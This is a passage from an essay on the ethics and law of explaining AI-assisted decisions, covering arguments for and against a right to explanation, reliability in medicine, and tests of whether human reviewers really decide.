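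This argument doesn't depend on AI. Jongepier and Keymolen defend a "symmetry thesis", according to which a decision isn't more objectionable just because a machine played the larger part in making it. They think that if an overworked doctor phones to say you have heart problems and need surgery, without explaining further, you have the same complaint as you would if a program had made the diagnosis. They also doubt that purely automated decisions exist, because people choose the training data and thresholds and decide to use the system, and those people can give reasons. AI makes the duty to explain more pressing only because we tend to understand algorithms less well than we understand each other.

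Vredenburgh agrees that human bureaucracies can be opaque in much the same way. If the symmetry thesis is right, people who make important decisions about others must be able to give their reasons, whether or not they use AI. An official who relies on a score would have to be able to say why relying on it made sense, but there would be no special rule that AI advice must be explainable.

### When explaining makes decisions worse

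In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz ask whether the interest in self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation, and conclude that it can't. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone else can check it.
2. In some settings, decision-makers can't lay down the criteria for a good decision in advance and have to discover them.
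3. In those open-ended settings, reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy.
4. Requiring "thick" explanations there would systematically lower the quality of decisions.
5. So the interest in self-advocacy can't, by itself, ground a general right to them.

The conflict might arise among humans when, for example, a company hires its first head of research. The panel has no checklist and works out what it wants partly by meeting the candidates. Suppose it must give every rejected candidate reasons that an outsider could check. It could judge candidates only on things like degrees and years of experience. Its explanations would then be true and verifiable, but it would probably hire a worse head of research. Or it could use its full judgement and still cite degrees and experience in its rejection letters. Outsiders could then check the stated facts, but the explanation would be false.

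Cordasco and Véliz say that a similar trade-off exists in AI. A learned model can be accurate because it finds patterns that nobody listed beforehand. If its developers restrict it to criteria that people can state and check, it may miss some of those patterns and lose accuracy, though the amount varies. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that models people can read directly may predict reoffending as well as opaque ones do, though they can cost more to develop.

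Vredenburgh could reply that her right requires only high-level rules, not thick explanations, and lets a complex system keep making the predictions. But this doesn't fully answer the objection. If these rules didn't produce the decision, an explanation based on them may be unreliable, and she agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful.

A better reply is that many official decisions aren't open-ended. Parliament decides in advance who is entitled to emergency support, and the law defines fraud, but the agency has to discover which signs go with it. So the officer can explain a refusal by the legal criteria without any loss of accuracy, even if nobody can explain the 87 without making the model worse. The trade-off is then a reason to demand less explanation of the advice, but not of the decision. It gives employers more leeway, because much of hiring is open-ended.

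Cordasco and Véliz think that legality, fairness and trust can each justify a duty to give thick explanations. A benefits agency would still have to give reasons when the law requires them, and an employer facing evidence of discrimination plausibly would too. Cordasco and Véliz are therefore closer to Vredenburgh than they seem, because she values self-advocacy largely because she thinks unavoidable institutions can't be fair or legitimate without it. They and Vredenburgh disagree most about a rejected applicant who has no legal claim or sign of unfair treatment and only wants to know how to do better. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, also oppose a general right, which they consider often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, but they accept that explanations sometimes matter.

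### Asking a machine for its reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that automated systems can hardly supply the explanations people want for their decisions. She starts with the idea that we can at least partly explain an event by finding what made a difference to it. If a bank refuses you a mortgage but would have granted it if you'd had a longer loan history, then your loan history made a difference.

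Often that isn't enough, because you may also want to know *why* loan history matters to the bank. It might be a sign that people use credit responsibly, or it might only correlate with wealth, which would make the refusal seem much less fair. You are then asking for a reason, the kind of explanation people give for their own actions.

Taylor sees three problems. With complex models, it isn't clear that anyone can reliably find out what made the difference to a decision. A model also has no motives, so asking for its reasons may not make sense; she compares it to asking a cloud why it rained on you. And if the reasons must come from the institution instead, the public would have to scrutinise companies and agencies far more closely than it scrutinised bank managers, which makes a right to explanation harder to justify. She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system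 consistently favours the rich, we can object to it without knowing how it does so.

The cloud comparison is less damaging when the system only advises, because an official with their own reasons makes the decision. Taylor allows that a system might have the reasons of the institution using it "by proxy", but says that institutions usually keep these reasons hidden. Taylor's objection here is to secrecy, and a right to explanation is one way to end it.

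Her argument is stronger when no person holds the reason behind a decision. The model, not an official, linked three changes of address to fraud, so the agency can honestly say only that this pattern predicted fraud in the past. That is a reason to use the score, but it doesn't tell a claimant what moving house has to do with honesty.

Judging by outcomes gives the individual even less basis for answering a decision. If the agency reports that 95% of its refusals are correct, a claimant still can't tell whether they are among the 5% who were wrongly refused. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect people's autonomy.

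### Error correction or respect

Contestability is the practical possibility of challenging a decision and having it changed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats it as central to people's agency, and Vredenburgh treats it as central to self-advocacy. An explanation doesn't automatically make a decision contestable. Some explanations tell people how to get a different result next time, which doesn't help someone who thinks the original result was wrong.

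Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that counterfactual explanations, which show what change in a person's details would have changed the outcome, can even increase the state's power. Suppose a child protection agency tells parents that its risk model would rate them as safe if they moved house or got mental health treatment. With their child at stake, they have little choice but to comply, and no way to question whether the advice makes sense. Pamuk would prefer officials to justify the whole system to the public by standards that the public has settled politically. That would make it easier to challenge the agency's policy, but parents with an upcoming hearing would also need an explanation of their own case.

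Metikoš and van Domselaar think the right way to make AI that assists judges explainable depends on why litigants should be able to contest it. Their examples are OxRec, which Sweden uses to predict whether inmates will reoffend, and a Dutch pilot in which a language model helps judges write criminal verdicts. The choices include whether to tell litigants how such a system works in general or how it produced one particular output, whether the explanation must be faithful to the system's workings or merely plausible, and whether to give up some accuracy, if necessary, to get a system that the court can explain.

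One answer is that contesting decisions corrects errors. On the economic version of this view, associated with the American judge Richard Posner, courts should minimise the combined cost of wrong verdicts and of running the procedure. Explanations are therefore worth having only if they cost less than the mistakes they prevent. Specific explanations are more useful than general ones because they let litigants find mistakes in their own cases. Unfaithful explanations may be worse than none, since a litigant could spend the hearing attacking a factor that hardly affected the score. On this view, a court could also justify using an opaque and error-prone system if it saved enough of the judges' time. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected that trade-off because he thought people with the law on their side are entitled to win even if society is worse off. But he too valued procedure because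 it leads to correct decisions.

The other answer is that letting people contest decisions shows respect for them, either as rational agents or as members of a community, even if the decision stands. Metikoš and van Domselaar favour a version that emphasises people's relationships and whether the right to an explanation works in practice.

The two answers have different implications if a court can catch mistakes without involving the litigant. Suppose a second team of judges secretly rechecks every AI-assisted sentence and corrects all the errors. Nobody would then need an explanation to get a correct sentence, but a prisoner who never learned why he got six years could still complain that the court had treated him like an object. Respect is also a reason to reject plausible but false explanations, even harmless ones, because they present false reasons as real ones. But respect doesn't obviously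 require explaining how the model works. If the judge weighed the risk score, listened to the defendant's objections to it and honestly explained the sentence, it is hard to see how a diagram of the model's workings would show the defendant more respect. Technical detail is much more useful to someone trying to prove that the score was wrong.

### Whether evidence would serve a challenger better

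In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that an explanation isn't enough for the person a decision is about. A lender might tell an applicant that it refused her because of a short credit history and high debts. She understands the refusal, but she can't check the figures, compare herself with other applicants or see whether correcting an error would change the result. Even if she could, she might have nowhere to appeal, the reviewers might have no clear standards, or nobody might act on a successful appeal.

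Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Of those, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 in which they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 in which they had none. Success included settlements of at least $50,000. When challengers had evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Challengers lost all four cases in which they had a detailed explanation but no evidence.

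These figures are weak evidence and don't show that access causes success. Stewart coded all the cases alone and warns that lawyers may turn down cases they can't prove. The coding rule is also partly circular. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded "partial access" if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system and "none" if their claims stayed general, so some cases may have been coded as having access *because* they were strong. The safest conclusion is that people who can't say anything specific about a system rarely win a challenge to it in court.

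Stewart proposes that, within 30 days of an adverse decision, people could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case to the model that scored them and see how the score changes. In Stewart's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This doesn't get her the job, but it gives her grounds for appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference. The company could cheat by making its system behave better during tests, so Stewart adds unannounced inspections.

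The right would apply to advisory scores too. An employer might say that a human reached the same conclusion independently. Stewart replies that if the score influenced the human, the employer must explain why the score is so sensitive to a graduation year, and if it didn't, it is odd that the employer uses it. Unlike Jongepier and Keymolen, Stewart thinks algorithms call for special rights, partly because a lawyer can cross-examine an official but not a model.

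Maria's test results are themselves a kind of explanation, since they show what made a difference to her score, but now she chooses the questions. Vredenburgh's point about Kyle Behm still applies, though. Someone has to know which details are worth changing and how to recognize a suspicious result, and a person without expert help may waste all 50 attempts.

The benefits claimant's most useful evidence might have nothing to do with the model. If the agency's records show that the tenancy agreement arrived two days before the refusal, the stated ground for the refusal is wrong. Challenging the score would take more work. Stewart would let only licensed representatives test fraud systems, so an adviser would have to resubmit the claim without the changes of address. If the score then fell from 87 to 50, that would show that the moves had put the claimant over the threshold, but not that the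 agency was wrong to count them. To argue that it was wrong, the claimant would still need to know why the agency thinks moving house is a sign of fraud.

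## Philosophical arguments against the claim: reliability or justification may be enough

Most cancer patients would probably rather get the right dose of chemotherapy from a machine nobody understands than the wrong dose from a doctor who can explain it. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that AI advice needs to be reliable but does not need to be explainable. Others object to requiring explainability because human decision-makers are opaque too, or because they think an official who can defend a decision on its merits does not have to explain how it was reached.

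### Reliability in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about accuracy than about explanation, because medical theories are so often wrong. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge stands up because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors know far fewer of the causes at work in their patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. This treatment also had a plausible theory behind it, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group.

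London infers that some patients will suffer if doctors choose a less accurate system because they can follow its reasoning. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". But he wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has been tested, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

One of London's examples is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, which was true because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and adjust the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under current care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different task, deciding who needs intensive care. His rule would prevent that mistake if somebody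 noticed that the tasks were different, and one of the easier ways to notice is to see that asthma lowers the predicted risk.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain why a doctor may believe a system that nobody can follow. On their theory, computational reliabilism, a doctor has good grounds to believe an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four things show that a process is reliable:

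- checks against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether a result reflects the real phenomenon or only a quirk of the model
- a record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

The reliabilist's standard requires more than a high score on a test. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might score well and still fail the standard, because experts know that the shape of a face isn't evidence of crime.

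Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods don't solve the problem of opacity. Suppose a second program reports that a skin-cancer classifier relied on the size, shape and colour of a mole. The doctor needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque as the first. This is a good argument against taking such reports at face value. But by the reliabilist's own standard, a doctor could believe an explanation method that had passed enough tests. The argument also doesn't apply to models simple enough for people to read directly.

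Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability gives a doctor grounds for believing a result but not yet for acting on it. If an algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once to be safe, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The prediction doesn't settle who is right. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to discuss the options with patients, which means explaining the treatments but not the algorithm. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues accept some of these arguments in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), but still see reasons for fear.

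### Krishnan's three problems

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people who call for interpretable models mistake one possible solution for the problem itself. She takes three problems that interpretability is supposed to solve and suggests another way to solve each.

The first is that decision-makers need a justification for believing the system's output. Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, answers that a reliable process provides one.

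The second is discrimination. An agency can compare outcomes across groups and correct the disparities without understanding the model. This is a strong answer for detection. The Department for Work and Pensions found through such a comparison that its advances model over-referred older claimants. Outcome figures are less helpful for deciding what to do next, since they don't show whether the disparity comes from the training data, the threshold or a real difference between the groups.

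Finally, a person who disagrees with the system has to reconcile its judgement with their own. Krishnan suggests that it's enough to know which features the system used. This helps a little, because if the benefits officer knows that the fraud model doesn't use tenancy agreements, the officer can treat the missing agreement as new evidence that isn't already included in the score of 87. But the officer can't learn from a list of features whether the 87 comes mainly from the claimant's three changes of address, which the officer may know to be innocent. Buijsman doubts Krishnan's answer too, because people in experiments have gained little from seeing how much each feature counted.

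### Is medicine a special case?

Lazar thinks the argument from accuracy proves too much, because if good results were all that mattered, nobody would have reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator. He grants that most people would choose a poorly understood treatment over a well-understood one that works less well, but he attributes this to three features of medicine: researchers can measure whether a treatment works, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing.

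Lazar thinks these conditions often fail when people use AI to govern. When a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts a new arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released, and Lazar says that randomised trials are inconceivable here. That seems too strong. A court could show the score to a random half of its judges, then compare the two groups' detention rates and the rearrest rates of the people they release. The trial couldn't show whether the court was right to detain a particular person, just as a drug trial can't show whether the drug cured a particular patient.

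Testing is therefore possible outside medicine, but it takes deliberate effort. An agency that examines only claims with high fraud scores never learns how much fraud it missed among the low-scoring ones, so it has to examine some of those too.

Trust and shared interests are harder to establish between a claimant and an agency under pressure to cut fraud. Good test results don't fully make up for this, because the agency decides what to test and which mistakes to count.

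Medicine doesn't always meet the three conditions either. A hospital might buy a system to save money, and a system that works in one hospital may fail in the next. Durán and Jongsma mention that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* argues that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it makes a model less likely to work in new settings or leads doctors and machines to make worse decisions together. On that view, explanation is worth having when it improves results, and how often it does is a factual question.

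### An accurate system and a less accurate decision

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results have a reason to want explanations. A system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it, because people sometimes reject good advice and accept bad advice.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an agency handles 1,000 claims, and the only question about each is whether to pay it or refuse it. The system recommends the right answer 90% of the time, and an officer working alone gets 75% right. With the system's help, the officer accepts 80% of its right recommendations and rejects 40% of its wrong ones. When there are only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation means making the right decision. So together they are right

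0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76% of the time.

The officer corrects 40 of the system's mistakes but overturns 180 of its right answers, so the agency gains only one percentage point of accuracy from buying a very accurate system.

Now suppose the system gives explanations so good that the officer accepts 90% of right advice and rejects 60% of wrong advice. The pair is then right

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 87% of the time.

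| Arrangement (invented figures) | Right decisions per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | 750 |
| Officer with unexplained advice | 760 |
| Officer with well-explained advice | 870 |
| System alone | 900 |

In this example, explanations prevent 110 wrong decisions without making the system more accurate. Whether real explanations do anything like this is an open question.

But the last row is a problem for anyone who defends explanation by its results. Even with good explanations, the officer overturns 90 right answers to correct 60 wrong ones. An officer who rejects a tenth of the right advice would have to catch nine tenths of the system's mistakes to match the system's accuracy. An agency that cares only about the number of right decisions should therefore prefer explained advice to unexplained advice, and prefer removing the officer to both. Bjerring and Busch make a similar point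 about doctors in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They say that if AI becomes more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will have at least a prima facie duty to align their verdicts with it. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, there is no objection to it based on results. His solution is to give AI a different role in the decision.

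Counting right decisions treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose all 90 of the officer's bad corrections pay fraudulent claims, and all 60 good ones reverse wrongful refusals of honest people. Removing the officer would then stop 90 fraudulent payments and leave 60 honest people without emergency support. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment should keep the officer.

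Buijsman argues that explanations can also improve results over time by helping people correct mistakes after a decision. A claimant who can see the data can point out a wrong date of birth, but they need to know the system's reasoning to object to it. Developers could also repair a system more precisely if they knew why it had failed. He admits that this last hope may be partly wishful, because developers often can't do much with such knowledge except retrain the system on different data.

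Blackman and Veerapen (2025) review the medical debate in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* and find a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This is nearly the opposite of the recommendation in the table. People who accept opaque advice *because* a doctor stays in charge must think that the doctor contributes something besides accuracy, or that doctors are better at spotting bad advice than the invented officer is.

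### Are people any more transparent?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold AI to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill criticizes this argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reducing it to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to complain that the AI should be more transparent.

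The first premise has some force. A benefits officer who hesitates, looks at a score and refuses a claim may not know afterwards how much the score mattered.

Lazar thinks this view of human reasoning is too pessimistic, but his main reply doesn't depend on that. Institutions can explain a decision without knowing what went on in the officer's mind, for instance by stating what procedure the officer followed and what rationale the officer gave.

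If institutions only have to explain their procedures, an agency that uses an opaque model can do so too. Lazar accepts this consequence, so the double-standard argument fails against him. It works much better against anyone who insists on tracing every calculation in the model but is satisfied with a signed letter from the officer.

Still, the officer's letter commits the agency to treating a particular fact as a reason, which a score of 87 doesn't do. If an officer refuses a claim because a tenancy agreement is missing, and the agency then pays another claimant who also has none, the first claimant can point to the inconsistency.

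Even if people and machines are equally opaque, it doesn't follow that their opacity is acceptable. Jongepier and Keymolen, who also reject a special standard for AI, conclude that people are entitled to reasons from both.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. One reason for a stricter standard is scale, since a flaw in a model affects every office that uses it. Another is that machine errors are harder to anticipate. Most people know roughly how tired or prejudiced officials go wrong, but few tired drivers would make the mistake in Buijsman's example, in which Tesla's driving software took the full moon for an orange traffic light.

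Models are easier to examine than people in one respect. An auditor can run the same claim through a model a thousand times, changing only the surname, while an officer would soon become suspicious. Agencies that use models can therefore supply more evidence, which is a reason to expect more from them, but that evidence consists of test results rather than reasons.

A stricter standard does harm if it keeps a better system out of use. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports one research team's conclusion that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people may be bad for society. The magazine adds that someone has to show that the algorithm is more accurate. Anyone who relies on the double-standard argument therefore needs the same evidence of accuracy that reliabilists need.

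### Justification in place of explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that the people an algorithm affects have a right to a justification, not an explanation. They distinguish the reason that moves someone to act from a reason that counts in favour of acting. They say explanation methods are meant to reveal what led to an output but fail, because they only build a simple imitation of the model after the fact. But people can offer reasons in favour of a decision however opaque the model is. They compare this to an appeal, where the reviewing judge asks whether the reasons in the judgment are sound, not whether the trial judge secretly favours prosecutors.

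Suppose an algorithm places a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. According to Babic and colleagues, what matters to Tom is a moral defence of the queue. That defence might appeal to each patient's need, chance of a successful transplant and life expectancy, and it might rule out any role for race. If the algorithm put 50 older White patients in poor health ahead of 50 young Black patients in good health, Tom's place would be hard to defend, and people could see that without looking inside the model.

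Two other examples from Babic and colleagues suggest that justification often depends on explanation. In one, a policy of treating the sickest flu patients first results in Black patients being refused four times as often as White patients. Babic and colleagues say that whether this undermines the policy may depend on why it happens. White patients might really be sicker, or doctors might be missing illness in Black patients. To defend the policy, someone has to find out which it is, and that means explaining the outcome.

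In the other example, a simple organ-allocation algorithm is fair except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't always lead people to trust it. But it also shows that understanding a system can reveal a flaw that a check of its outcomes could miss. A table of outcomes by age, race and medical need might look acceptable, and nobody would think to compare patients by the cars they drive.

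The comparison with an appeal also has a weakness. A trial judge gives reasons at the time, and the appeal court holds the judge to them, but an official who works out a defence after seeing the algorithm's answer can choose whichever reason sounds best. Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that American courts judge a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and are suspicious of new ones. Babic and colleagues themselves accept that an appeal court should care whether the trial judge took a bribe. They also value justifications partly as a check on power, because officials have to say something that others can criticise. That check is weak if the reasons officials give need not have played any part in the decision.

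The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer also put justification ahead of explanation. As Brandes summarises their view, explainability isn't enough to make an algorithmic decision legitimate, and the key requirements are that people can justify and contest it. Explanation may still be necessary, even if it isn't enough.

They have also proposed that people contest a decision by suggesting a different dividing line between acceptance and refusal and testing it against the system's own. Buijsman objects that nobody knows where an opaque system draws its line, so it's hard to say how the alternative differs or why it would be better. The objection is probably too strong. A claimant could propose that the fraud model ignore changes of address by people escaping violence, and the agency could run last year's claims through both versions. If the changed model caught as much fraud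 and stopped fewer honest people, that would be a good reason to adopt it, even if nobody could describe either line. But the claimant would first have to know that changes of address affected the decision.

### Robbins on the explanations available now

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that the explanations we can get from opaque models never meet an ethical need. If people can check an output, they don't need an explanation of it. A biopsy, for instance, will show whether a program was right to call a mole cancerous. If they can't check the output, as when a program picks the "best" applicant for a job, they need to evaluate the considerations behind the choice. An accurate explanation would then be useful, but nobody can tell whether the explanation is accurate. Robbins compares current explanation methods to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring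 committee chose someone, without letting the two committees talk.

The argument about checking does not cover people who must act before they can check the advice, and reasons are still useful to them. Doctors will biopsy a mole that the program calls cancerous, but they may well leave alone one that it calls harmless. Similarly, a benefits agency's investigation might establish the truth months after a family needed the money.

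Robbins also allows that an imperfect explanation can help scientists. If it draws attention to an unexpected feature of cancerous moles, they can test whether the feature matters. An auditor could surely use one in the same way. If the explanation of a fraud score points to changes of address, the auditor can alter the addresses and see whether the score changes. Even if the explanation is wrong, it will have given the auditor something to test. Imperfect explanations therefore have some ethical use, though not as reasons to give a claimant.

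Robbins recommends avoiding opaque models altogether where interpretability is a requirement, so even if he is right, it doesn't follow that officials may use them freely. A defender of explanation could accept his whole argument and still conclude that employers shouldn't let an opaque model choose whom to hire.

### What, how and who

Lazar's general reply to people who would settle for justification is that it shows only that a decision was acceptable, not how it was made or who had the right to make it. When a decision turns out to be indefensible, as in the Robodebt scheme, there is no justification to give, yet the public has a particularly strong interest in knowing what happened.

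Babic and colleagues can answer part of this, because they allow a justification to defend the process as well as the result. They suggest that it might be fair to distribute scarce vaccines at random in an emergency. But to defend a queue because its order was set by lottery, someone has to know that it was. A justification that covers the process therefore needs much the same information about rules and procedures that Lazar wants from an explanation.

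The question of who decides is harder for Babic and colleagues. Suppose a software company's engineers choose the weights for the kidney queue on their own initiative and happen to produce the same order a medical ethics committee would have chosen. Babic and colleagues could then give Tom a sound moral defence of his place in the queue, but he could still ask who gave the engineers the authority to decide it.

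## When advice becomes the decision, and whose reasons count

Tom's complaint that engineers decided his place in the kidney queue is justified only if they did decide it. The software company might reply that its system only recommended an order, which a doctor then approved. Agencies and employers often defend advisory systems this way. If the defence works, the reasons that need explaining are those of the person who approved the recommendation, and perhaps the AI can stay opaque.

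Suppose the fraud model in the invented benefits office flags 100 claims as high risk. Without the score, the officers would refuse 40 of them. After seeing it, they refuse 97, including those 40, and write reasons for each refusal. An officer read, decided and signed every claim, yet the score changed 57 outcomes.

### How to tell who decided

The easiest way to test whether a score advised or decided is to look at who signed the decision. The officers signed all 97 refusals, so by this test the score only advised them, but the result would be the same in an office that ignored the score. A signature does at least identify someone who must answer for the decision. The non-delegation principle in British administrative law is supposed to keep discretion with the proper decision-maker, but Butler (2025) argues in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*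 that it now permits a great deal of delegation and will deal poorly with algorithms. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, describes rules requiring human oversight as partly a tool managers can use to distribute accountability and liability, so at worst the officer's signature protects the agency without helping the claimant.

Another test is whether the officers can override the score. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, includes this in its draft guidance on "meaningful" human involvement, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the guidance, the person must have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect. This applies to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. An officer who may not override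 the score clearly isn't deciding, but permission to override it is little evidence that an officer is. The officers in the example had permission and used it three times. They might have used it more if their manager hadn't kept a list of everyone who paid a high-risk claim.

One could then count how often officers depart from the score. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition matters because agreement alone is poor evidence of influence. Suppose three offices each receive 100 flagged claims, and the officers who see the score still refuse every claim they would have refused without it.

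| Office (invented) | Refusals without the score | Refusals with the score | Departures from the score | Outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original office | 40 | 97 | 3 | 57 |
| Strict office | 97 | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| Sceptical office | 5 | 60 | 40 | 55 |

The score makes no difference in the strict office, although its records look just like the original office's. In the sceptical office, the score changes almost as many outcomes as in the original office, although the sceptical office departs from the score 40 times and so looks healthily independent.

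Two trials in American courts show the same thing with real decisions. Both tested a formula that uses a defendant's age and criminal history to recommend either release or cash bail, and researchers randomly chose the cases in which judges saw the recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, agreed with the formula in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,855 cases from Utah, where judges were much harsher than the formula. They imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of cases when they didn't see the recommendation and 46.1% when they did. Counting disagreements in both directions, Utah judges who saw the recommendation went against it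 in about 52% of cases, compared with about 24% in Dane County, but seeing it raised agreement by roughly six points in both places.

Totals can also hide a formula's effect. In Dane County, the judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the formula and 25.6% with it, but the formula made cash bail more common where it recommended cash bail and less common where it recommended release. The two effects nearly cancelled out.

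Independent information and time are better evidence of a human decision, since an officer who sees only a score of 87 can only accept or reject it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, suggest asking whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement without the system. A judge with a risk score could have, but a surgeon whose display overlays the patient's body with an AI's classification of the tissue could not. The benefits officers pass this test easily because they had the whole file. Yet in 57 cases they would have reached the opposite result if they had judged for themselves, so being able to judge independently does not mean that a person did.

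An agency can better gauge a score's influence by making officers record a provisional decision before they see it. The agency would then know on which 57 claims the decision changed and could ask the officers why. But officers who know that a score is coming may not try very hard the first time. Baum and Laux also describe a hospital doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that the doctor now judges risk the way the system does. An officer with years of experience of fraud scores might likewise have learned to imitate the model, and would then agree with it even before seeing the score. And a change of mind isn't proof of undue influence, since good advice ought to change people's minds sometimes.

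The last test is how close the output comes to stating the decision. A score labelled "high risk" is practically a recommendation to refuse the claim, whereas a note suggesting that the officer confirm the tenancy dates is not. But an output that is far from stating the decision can still settle it. If software picks the 50 job applications that a recruiter will open out of 1,000, it has rejected 950 people without recommending anyone for the job. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, point out that an automated early stage can rule out results even if a human has real input later. Reviewing their article for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Mireille Hildebrandt suggests that the focus on the final decision may be the most significant problem with European data protection law on automated decisions.

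### A difference of kind or of degree?

Baum and Laux think two roles a person can have differ in kind. They call the role a gate if the system can't produce a decision until the person acts, and a switch if the system goes ahead unless the person stops it. Suppose all the benefits officers are ill on the same day. If each refusal needs an officer's approval, nobody loses their money that day. If the system refuses flagged claims automatically unless an officer objects within an hour, all 100 claimants lose theirs.

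That difference should matter to an agency choosing between the two designs, but it doesn't separate augmentation from replacement. Baum and Laux accept that a person who must approve every output is still a gate even if they approve without thinking. Officers who click "refuse" every five seconds produce the same refusals as a system that runs by itself.

How far the output settles the decision looks like a matter of degree. The score could change none of the outcomes in the office, or one, or 57, and there is no number at which officers suddenly stop deciding. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur, who builds AI for government, gives an example in which nobody could count the outcomes the AI changed. Officials use AI to sort the public's comments on a proposed law into themes, then use the themes to decide what to do. There are several reasonable ways to sort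 the comments, and the choice affects which policies seem sensible afterwards. The more of these earlier judgements officials automate, the less freedom they have in the final decision.

A tool's influence can also vary from candidate to candidate within one process. On 31 March 2026 the ICO published the results of its work with more than 30 employers, a figure given in A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of the employers thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions in practice. In its case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager reads the green candidates' answers carefully, looks at some of the amber ones and rejects the red ones after a glance. The tool therefore augments the manager's decisions about green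 candidates but replaces them for red ones. Putting one label on the whole system would be a mistake, especially since the rejected candidates are the most likely to want an explanation.

The law can draw a line between advice and decisions even if the difference is one of degree, just as it can set a speed limit. For example, the EU's highest court has held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

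The same problem came up on a larger scale in November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that rival executives opposed a view common inside the AI company Anthropic, that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task. The benefits office shows how completing tasks can turn into governing, because whoever in effect assesses 100,000 claims is governing, even though each assessment is a task.

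### Do the written reasons explain the 57 refusals?

In one of the 57 claims, the officer's letter cites only the missing tenancy agreement. Without the score, the officer would have paid the claim even though the agreement was missing, so the missing agreement can't by itself explain the refusal.

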